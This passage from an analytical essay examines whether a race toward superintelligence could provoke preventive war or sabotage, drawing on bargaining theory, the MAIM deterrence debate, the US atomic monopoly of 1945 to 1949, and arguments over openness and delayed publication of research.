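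Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away or limit its new strength, so the other side no longer needs to attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their neighbours make compensating gains. For a technology, this could mean the follower accepting inspections or the leader sharing what it knows. But a concession can create a new commitment problem if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

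Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war. Two rivals for a prize that seems too hard to divide, such as control of the only superintelligence, could in principle toss a coin for it. That would do less damage than fighting, but neither could trust the other to accept losing.

### Fear of being hit first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied a different reason to act early. He asked whether two rational players could end up fighting because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both may prefer that nobody shoots, but the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to because he thinks the same about the householder.

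In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) analyses the same problem by giving peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack h, being surprised −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. If the other side attacks for no good reason with probability P, waiting has an expected value of (1 − P) − Ph and attacking has an expected value of (1 − P)h. Waiting is therefore better as long as P is less than 1 − h. If h is 0.5 and P is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. If P rises to 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2.

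Schelling found that the fears don't build on each other if both players know these odds and calculate correctly. If the basic risk is high enough to make one of them attack, the further fears add nothing. Otherwise, each can see that the other has no reason to attack.

The spiral does appear when people act out of nervousness or rely on an imperfect warning system. A radar operator who needs less evidence before reporting an attack will miss fewer real attacks, but will also mistake more seagulls for bombers. If one side fears an attack and makes its system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and makes its own system more sensitive too.

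This led Schelling to the odd conclusion that a state may benefit from improving its enemy's warning system, or from visibly weakening its own ability to surprise the enemy. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

Reciprocal fear can start a war between equally strong states whose strength never changes, if striking first brings an advantage. The commitment problem can lead to war without a first-strike advantage or any fear of attack, but only if power is shifting. A war from reciprocal fear could start within minutes of a false alarm, while a declining state might plan a preventive war for years.

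Fearon also shows how a first-strike advantage can rule out peace between two rational states. No agreement can hold if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. If a side has a 60 per cent chance of winning when it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance when it strikes second, and war costs each side 0.05, the gap of 0.2 exceeds the combined costs of 0.1, and at least one side will want to attack whatever the agreement. But Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. European governments in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

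### The side that expects to be second

While a dangerous technology is still being developed, the follower may be losing ground, and it fears what the leader will demand once the technology works. Once it does work, the leader fears what the follower will demand after catching up. This is why some Americans in the 1940s wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

The same arithmetic applies to the follower. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a war today but will have only a 5 per cent chance once the leader's project succeeds, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. Over two equal periods, attacking is worth 0.95 and peace is worth at most 1.10, so the follower shouldn't attack. But a decisive advantage might last much longer than the period before it. If the later period is worth four times as much as the first, attacking is the better choice, because it is worth 2.45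 and peace is worth at most 1.25.

The follower doesn't have to attack, though. It can also race, steal the technology or sabotage the leader's project.

### When racing is the selfish choice

People often treat racing as the only rational policy, because a state that pauses alone falls behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tests this with a model of two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model has four main variables: how far ahead one state is, the winner's advantage W, the uncertainty σ about whether and by whom superintelligence can be built, and the cost C of losing control of it. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control lowers both states' payoffs by C, which can exceed 1. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

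The model gives two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Putting numbers into the formulas for two equally advanced states gives:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
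| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning, and both pause if it would be more than 8.9 times that value. In between, they pause if each trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. A smaller advantage for the winner or greater uncertainty makes pausing easier.

If one state is well ahead, the follower may be the one that refuses to pause. For example, suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both pause, with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 2. The leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower prefers to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 10 to about 33 per cent.

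These results depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk, which the model's designers chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. With a 5 per cent risk, the first threshold in the top row rises from 1.6 to 2.9. If both states pause, one still wins in the end, and does so safely, so the model compares a reckless race with a careful one and leaves out a permanent ban. It also assumes that the contest happens once and ends when one side wins.

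The decision depends on how governments perceive the cost, C. The preprint argues that the perceived cost is rising, and cites warnings from scientists, opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes that governments set up from 2023. These are weak evidence about the governments that matter most. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find little sign that his administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They also doubt that China is racing yet, at least judging by its public statements and actions, but it may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that there is one.

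A follower can shorten the lead without starting a war by stealing the technology. If it expects its spies to succeed, it has less to fear from coming second and so less reason to attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutually assured destruction. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so its rivals will try to stop it. They could secretly degrade the AI's training or physically damage the data centres. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage an aggressive bid for dominance, none should attempt one. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines this proposal.

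Critics doubt that states could make this threat believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

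AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Like a radar operator watching for bombers, a follower watching a rival's AI project may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, but acting on weak evidence may lead it to sabotage a project that was no threat.

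In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics partly by separating a prediction from a recommendation. They predict that capable states will threaten sabotage anyway, and they recommend stabilising measures to turn this impulse into deterrence. The objections count more against the recommendation than the prediction. A threat too vague to deter a rival could still end in an attack, because a frightened government may act without a clear threshold or good intelligence.

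In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford divides the proposal into four claims, the first of which is that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that doubts this has much less reason to sabotage anyone.

### Would anyone attack an AI project?

An open attack on a rival's data centres would be more dangerous than covert sabotage. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make such an attack more or less likely, and rates the danger much lower than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do. Much depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI summarised the answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It added that teaching politicians how powerful AI could become might also make them readier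 to attack.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

They don't find these reasons conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race could make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. Because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides might enter a war expecting to win. For example, one side might not know that the other had already broken into its computers.

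The same uncertainty could also hold a government back, since it would be risking nuclear war to stop something that might never work. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether there is already a crisis, because a government that can wait for better evidence in peacetime may think it has no time to do so in a crisis.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

In the follower's example, the leader's project was certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it might fail, and that failure would leave the odds of winning a war even. On the best peace terms available, the follower should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a one in three chance of success. That threshold rises to 58 per cent if war would cost the follower 0.5 instead of 0.05, and to 86 per cent if war would cost it 1. Above a cost of 1.25, the follower shouldn't attack even if it is certain that the leader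 will succeed.

The attack's effects also have to last long enough. The example assumed that the winner of a war keeps everything for good. If victory only delayed the leader, so that the follower kept its winnings for two-fifths of the total time and got nothing afterwards, attacking would be worth 0.95 to the follower even at the original low cost, less than the 1.25 it could get from peace. Anyone planning to bomb data centres faces a serious version of this problem, since the researchers would still know how to build the AI and could start again elsewhere.

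These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that a calculating government would rarely attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project. To attack, it would have to believe that the project will probably succeed, that success will bring lasting dominance, that an attack will stop the project for good, and that the rival won't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage requires less confidence because the consequences for the attacker are milder, at least if the victim can't tell who did it or chooses not to escalate.

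A state can also make itself less afraid of coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes, instead of trying to win it or slow it down. Suppose such measures raised the follower's later chance of winning a war in the example from 5 to 20 per cent. At the original low cost of war, the follower would then have a reason to attack only if it thought the leader's project more likely than not to succeed.

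## What did the United States do with its atomic monopoly?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. A country in that position has a reason to attack its rival, or dictate terms to it, while it still can. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union and made few clear threats. This is reassuring about other monopolies only if the reasons for American restraint would also apply to them. One possible reason is that the bomb couldn't yet achieve very much.

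### A small arsenal

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a collection of American historical statistics, gives higher ones:

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined yield (megatons) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
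| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The two series probably describe the same stockpile at different times of year. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of the official totals for that year and the next, rounded up to a whole bomb. If the official totals are midsummer counts, this average estimates the stockpile at the end of December. Meilinger (2012) gives this reading some support. His history of Strategic Air Command, the force that would have dropped the bombs, puts the stockpile at nine bombs at the start of July 1946.

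In 1947 and 1948, the United States could not have used its atomic bombs at short notice. When officials briefed President Truman in April 1947, he was visibly shocked to learn that none of the bombs was assembled and that few people were trained to assemble one. The political scientist Paul Avey writes in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the Berlin crisis, that a year later a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews combined could prepare only two a day. From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. They all belonged to one group in New Mexico and could reach the Soviet Union only from bases abroad.

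The crews were not very accurate either. In July 1946, at the Bikini tests in the Pacific, a bomber crew that had practised for months aimed an atomic bomb at a battleship painted bright red. The weather was perfect, but according to Meilinger the bomb missed by nearly half a mile. By the end of that year, Strategic Air Command had half the people it was supposed to have, and only six of its nine bomb groups had any aircraft.

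This weakness was partly a choice. In September 1945 the army's air staff asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, replied that the number was excessive. The public wanted the troops home, and the government let most of its wartime air force deteriorate. A government that planned to exploit its monopoly would presumably have built more bombs and kept more crews.

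### What an atomic attack could have achieved

The American war plans of the period all assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. Kenneth Condit describes them in his official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), which includes the chapter *The FY1951 Military Budget*. Under HALFMOON, which the Chiefs approved in May 1948, American and allied troops would have fallen back to the Rhine and then to French and Italian ports for evacuation. Bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and Okinawa would have begun an air offensive within 15 days.

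TROJAN, approved in January 1949, listed targets in 70 Soviet cities. Destroying them all would take 133 atomic bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The Chiefs thought that the stockpile plus two months' production would be enough. If Gartner's figure of 110 describes the end of 1948, they were about right, since the country built 123 bombs in 1949, or roughly ten a month. Assembling the bombs was the harder problem. The air force meant to complete the attack in about 30 days, but at the mid-1948 rate, assembling 133 bombs would have taken more than two months.

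The next plan, OFFTACKLE, called for 292 atomic bombs in the first three months. Planners still expected to lose most of Western Europe and to need about two years before returning with an invasion force.

In a 1949 report to the Joint Chiefs, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues predicted that the first atomic attacks under the TROJAN war plan would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, though the Soviets could repair some of the damage. They expected severe damage to oil refining, which would quickly leave all the Soviet armed forces critically short of fuel and then gradually reduce their ability to fight. But the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the people, and it would probably make most of the population more willing to fight. Soviet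 armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East.

The committee's report was fairly sober. The navy had budgetary reasons to play down strategic bombing and the air force to play it up, but the committee had two members from each service. The Joint Chiefs agreed with most of its conclusions, though they warned that the psychological predictions were only informed opinion. Harmon's committee also thought the bomb would be a major asset in any war and that using it early would bring enormous advantages, doubting only that it would win the war alone.

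The estimate probably overstated what the bombers could do, because the committee was told to assume that every bomb would be delivered and that half would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. In 303 bombing runs, half the bombs would have landed within 10,100 feet of the aiming point, according to Avey's chapter. If the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, only about 6 per cent would have landed within 3,000 feet.

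Even successful bombing might not have saved the countries the United States wanted to protect. The National Security Archive has documented a discussion in which General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, asked what good it would do to destroy Russian industry if the Soviets had overrun Europe.

### Who wanted to use the monopoly

Several prominent people nevertheless argued for using the advantage before it disappeared. They wanted different things, and later writers have often quoted them loosely.

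Groves came close to proposing a permanent policy of disarming strikes. In a January 1946 memorandum on the future of the army, later printed in the State Department's documentary series, he wrote that if Americans were "truly realistic instead of idealistic" they would let no country not firmly allied with them make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. But he didn't propose an immediate attack on the Soviet Union. He thought the United States needed either an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy for itself and its dependable allies.

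The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to create an international authority that would control atomic weapons. In a private letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, an American psychoanalyst, he accepted that the Soviets would probably overrun Western Europe in a war but thought the war would still be worth fighting. After he spoke at Westminster School in London that November, newspapers reported him as saying that the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or submit to Russian rule. Russell protested to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make their readiness clear to the Soviet government.

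In the 1950s Russell denied that he had ever supported preventive war. Then in 1959 he told the BBC interviewer John Freeman that it was "entirely true" that he had, and that he didn't repent of it. He said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to carry out the threat. On the whole, "ultimatum" seems a better description of his position than "preventive war", though the difference would have mattered little if Stalin had refused.

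The evidence about the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the bomb, is weaker. People often quote him as saying that if you proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if you said five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock. The remark comes from Clay Blair's 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, which dates it to 1950. In a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann called a total armed collision with the Soviet Union probable and concluded that the United States should arm as fast as it could, but he didn't urge an attack. He may well have urged one in conversation, but an obituary is weak evidence for his exact words.

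In a public speech in Boston on 25 August 1950, Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and that Americans would then become the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department immediately disowned the speech. Hanson Baldwin, the military correspondent of the *New York Times*, believed that Matthews was floating the idea for Louis Johnson, the defence secretary. A few days later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

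Matthews's speech came after the Soviet test of August 1949, as did von Neumann's remark, if Blair dated it correctly. By then the monopoly was over, but the American advantage was larger than ever. The United States had nearly 300 bombs by mid-1950, and the Soviet Union had very few.

### The official refusal

Truman's government rejected preventive war both before and after the Soviet test. In November 1948 Truman approved NSC 20/4, a policy paper that ruled out starting a war with the Soviet Union and said that the United States should pursue its aims by other means. The month after Anderson's and Matthews's remarks began appearing in the newspapers, he called preventive war a weapon of dictators in a radio address to the country.

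The fullest explanation is in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950. It took the argument for war seriously. Some supporters of war thought that democracies would never mobilise properly without one, and *NSC 68* called this a powerful argument in the light of history. The Council also expected that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. In theory, these are close to ideal conditions for a preventive war.

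The paper's first objection, a military one, was that an atomic attack would be a powerful blow but wouldn't make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still occupy most or all of Eurasia. The long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe that the United States was trying to defend.

The other objections were moral and political. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and the shock of being responsible for one would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Even after a victory, the United States would struggle to create a satisfactory international order and would be little closer to winning the argument over communism.

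The Council rejected a planned war against a rising rival, but its paper allowed the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was already "on its way or about to be delivered". In doing so, the Council accepted the risk that a false alarm could set off the kind of hurried war Schelling worried about, in which each side attacks because it believes the other is about to.

It also said that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviets into acceptable agreements. It preferred to use the bomb to deter Soviet aggression while the United States and its allies built up their other forces.

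### Attempts at leverage

American officials sometimes hoped the bomb would help them in negotiations. The clearest early case is Secretary of State James Byrnes. Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in his diary in September 1945 that Byrnes wanted to have the bomb in his pocket at the coming conference of foreign ministers in London.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, raised the subject himself at a reception, asking Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes answered that southerners carried their artillery there, and that he would pull out a bomb if Molotov didn't stop stalling. Everyone laughed, according to the diary of Byrnes's assistant Walter Brown. Molotov kept refusing American demands about Romania and Bulgaria, and the conference broke up in early October without an agreement. When the ministers met again in Moscow in December, Byrnes settled for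 small changes to the two governments.

David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the American monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more careful about using force, because they feared a war. It also made them less willing to compromise, because they feared that concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He had an obvious reason to say this whether or not he believed it, and Avey finds that Soviet leaders privately feared an American atomic strike if war came.

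#### Iran, 1946

Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after 2 March 1946, the date by which they had agreed to leave. Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support, and the troops were gone by May. In 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. The White House explained the same day that he hadn't meant the word literally. In 1980 *Time* published Senator Henry Jackson's version, in which Truman had threatened the Soviet ambassador with the bomb.

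No document supports either story. The State Department's historians searched its files and found diplomatic protests but no ultimatum. Iran had also given the Soviets a reason to leave by promising them an oil agreement. Iran later broke that promise, and the troops did not return. The bomb may have contributed to that caution, but the crisis is not a documented case of atomic blackmail.

#### Berlin, 1948

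In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western-occupied parts of Berlin. Truman rejected a proposal to send an armed convoy, and the Americans and British supplied the city by air. In July the United States also sent two groups of B-29s to Britain, 60 aircraft in all, according to Project 1947, a website that collects documents from the period. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, and many people assumed that these carried atomic bombs.

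The aircraft could not have carried out an atomic attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* describes them as non-nuclear, and a letter in The New York Review of Books, drawing on the historian Ken Young, adds that the air force had to buy ordinary explosives for them from the British. The Soviets may have known that the threat was hollow, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for them, had learned enough to tell Stalin that the American stockpile was small and hard to deliver.

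The blockade continued for ten months after the bombers arrived, so they didn't frighten Stalin into lifting it quickly, but they may have helped restrain him. Soviet forces harassed the aircraft supplying Berlin but didn't shoot them down, even though they could have easily defeated the western garrisons. Avey attributes this restraint partly to fear of a war that would turn nuclear. He points out that the Soviets chose an isolated place for the confrontation, made few preparations for a larger war, and accepted defeat when the airlift succeeded. But he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American atomic response during the crisis. He infers their fear from their general views and from behaviour that would fit several explanations.

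The bomb seems to have been more useful for discouraging new Soviet moves than for reversing old ones. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and the Soviet military ordered its ships and planes to stay away from Hokkaido. In 1946 the Soviets dropped their demands on Turkey after Turkey rejected them with Western support. But the monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Poland or Romania, or prevent the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948.

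### Evidence from later nuclear threats

Political scientists distinguish deterrence (persuading someone not to act) from compellence (making them do something or give something up). Exploiting a monopoly would mostly require compellence. The two best-known quantitative studies of the subject appeared in the same journal in 2013 and seem to contradict each other.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state backed a demand with a threat of force. They counted a threat as successful if the target met the demand without a serious fight. About a fifth of the threats from nuclear states succeeded, compared with about a third of those from states without nuclear weapons. After allowing for factors such as the balance of conventional forces and what was at stake, they found no sign that nuclear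 weapons made a threat more likely to work.

They explain this by arguing that a compellent threat is effective when the challenger can either seize what it demands or carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons usually meet neither condition. They can't capture a disputed province and leave it usable, and a state that used them over one would face outrage, lose allies and perhaps provoke retaliation.

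Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between states that both had nuclear weapons. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave 52 entries. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its main goals a little over half the time, and the state with the smaller one about one time in six. Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first.

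Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the entries aren't independent. One crisis with several participants can produce many entries, so 52 entries contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. But their own data include only explicit threats, so they would miss any success a nuclear state achieved without making one.

The results are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Nuclear weapons could be useless for extracting most concessions and still help a state prevail in a crisis already under way, often by defending what it has. Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is more relevant to judging a monopoly because it includes threats by nuclear states against states without the bomb. Kroenig's study excludes such cases by design, so it has none from 1945 to 1949. Neither study provides much evidence about a weapon that would let its holder disarm a rival.

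### Would the same restraint hold with a stronger weapon?

The shortage of bombs explains well why the United States held back in the first years of its monopoly. If a useful arsenal begins at 50 bombs, which the United States had by about the middle of 1948, it had one for only 14 of the 49 months before the Soviet test. But it continued to hold back after the shortage ended. In mid-1950 the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could deliver its nearly 300 bombs, and the Soviet Union could hardly strike back at American territory. The government still rejected both preventive war and coercion. With a stronger weapon, shortage might not restrain anyone even at first, since a few copies could be enough.

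The Soviet army was probably the most important restraint on the United States. In March 1949 the western powers could muster about ten divisions in Europe, while the Soviets had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and well over a hundred more at home. American planners expected them to conquer the continent within months, perhaps within two. Western Europe was in effect a hostage. A weapon that could halt an invasion or cut Soviet commanders off from their troops within days would have freed it. But a rival that could inflict serious harm in some other way before it lost, such as with a few hidden nuclear warheads, could still restrain the holder of that weapon.

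The influence of morality is harder to judge, because moral concerns and military caution both favored the same policy. Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody and said he prayed he would never have to use them again, but he also said he would if necessary. The United States had burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, and the war plan he would have relied on in 1949 might have killed 2.7 million people. The moral objections in official papers were more to starting a war than to killing civilians in one.

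That objection could still hold for a stronger weapon, but it would be weaker if the weapon could disarm a rival with few deaths or be used in secret, because the public can't object to an attack it never hears about. The strength of the objection also depends on who governs. Truman led a democracy and needed the good opinion of free allies, but a dictator in the same position might not have cared.

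American officials also overestimated how long their monopoly would last. Groves thought that the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A government that expects to keep its monopoly for another four years has little reason to start a war right away. Matthews and Anderson publicly called for war after the Soviet test, which suggests that complacency had helped to keep the peace, though the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 must have contributed to their calls too. Complacency can't be relied on to prevent war during the next monopoly, because a government could just as easily underestimate its lead. If its intelligence service wrongly reported that a rival was only months away, the government would feel pressure to act while it was still ahead.

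## When is delaying publication warranted?

The danger that a discovery's holder will exploit the monopoly favors publishing everything at once, while the danger that criminals and hostile states will learn the method favors publishing nothing. Usually both dangers exist, so the right choice depends on who gains from publication and on what people would do with the extra time.

### How openness changes a race

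*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) considers what happens when AI developers release source code promptly and publish freely about algorithms and ideas. The most important effect is to narrow the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.

A narrow lead leaves a developer little time to pause for safety work. Bostrom supposes that a method of controlling an AI takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer a year ahead can do this and keep its lead, but one only three months ahead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. The same applies to a safety measure that makes an AI worse, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower. The more competitors are near the front, the more likely at least one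 of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

On the other hand, a closer race makes it less likely that one small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has AI, no small group can have AI superpowers.

Bostrom tentatively concludes that a closer race would be worse for humanity's long-term survival. Two of his reasons are that the leader would have less room to slow down and that many independent powers would find it harder to coordinate. For example, if someone could cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, and protection were prohibitively expensive, someone would probably release it eventually in a world with many independent decision-makers.

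The argument about slack assumes that the leader would spend its spare months on safety, but the leader could also spend them disarming or spying on its rivals. The case for keeping a leader's work closed therefore depends on how good the reasons are for trusting that leader.

Openness years before a technology becomes dangerous does much less harm, because the results would have spread by then anyway. A project might therefore start open and become secretive later. But Bostrom points out that a developer that can reverse its policy hasn't credibly promised to share anything, and that promise was one of the main benefits of openness.

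### Why secrecy favours large organisations

In a footnote, Bostrom models closed research, though he calls the model too simple to be realistic. It assumes that building an AI takes k key ideas and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers who share everything finds each idea within y years with probability 1 − e^(−rny). The group needs all k ideas, so its chance of building the AI in that time is (1 − e^(−rny))^k.

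With ry equal to 0.1, the formula gives:

| Ideas needed (k) | One researcher | Team of ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.91% | 40% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | about 290 |

If building the AI requires only one idea, the team's advantage over a lone researcher working in secret is a little smaller than the number of people on the team. If it requires three, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed, because the lone researcher has to find every idea without help.

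If ten independent researchers instead publish each idea as they find it, together they have the same 25 per cent chance as the team of finding all three. If each is equally likely to add the last idea, each has about a 2.5 per cent chance of finishing first, roughly 29 times the chance of a researcher working alone in secret. So secrecy strongly favours large organisations such as governments and big companies, while openness makes a group's chances roughly proportional to its size.

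There is an exception to the claim that openness protects the world from capture by a small group. If powerful computers are already plentiful and only one idea is missing, Bostrom says, openness makes capture more likely, because a few people could take everything that others have published, add the idea, and gain an enormous lead. If the main limit is computing power instead, publishing ideas helps a group much less if it can't afford the machines.

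### When knowledge helps defenders

Whether publication makes people safer depends on what the capability is for, as well as who gets it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine whether a published result is more useful to attackers or defenders.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers anyway. It also depends on how much more work they would have to do before they could use it.

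Publication helps defenders less if they already knew about the danger or would have found the result themselves. If it does tell them something new, its value depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Nearly all of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection than it seems. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is a reasonable argument for publishing software flaws, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

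Publishing nuclear designs helps attackers without helping defenders. If someone had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, countries like India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities but no better at protecting their own.

Other cases fall in between. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and a lock. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the customs of computer security, where fixes are cheaper than in locksmithing.

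Publication also helps more with some pathogens than others, depending on how quickly scientists can develop a treatment or vaccine. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and says it remains an open question how to shift such balances towards defence.

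Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from computer security, such as the claim that attackers would build their own version anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments applied to AI. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

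That conclusion applies less well to models that find software flaws, since programmers can fix what the models find. But AI also weakens the case for treating software flaws as the safe example. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before anyone else finds it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an attack. AI can now help many people find the same flaw cheaply, and the time from a patch to a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

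### Who a delay holds back

A delay affects some attackers more than others. Those who gain most from publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. A leading intelligence agency may be above the zone and a petty criminal below it.

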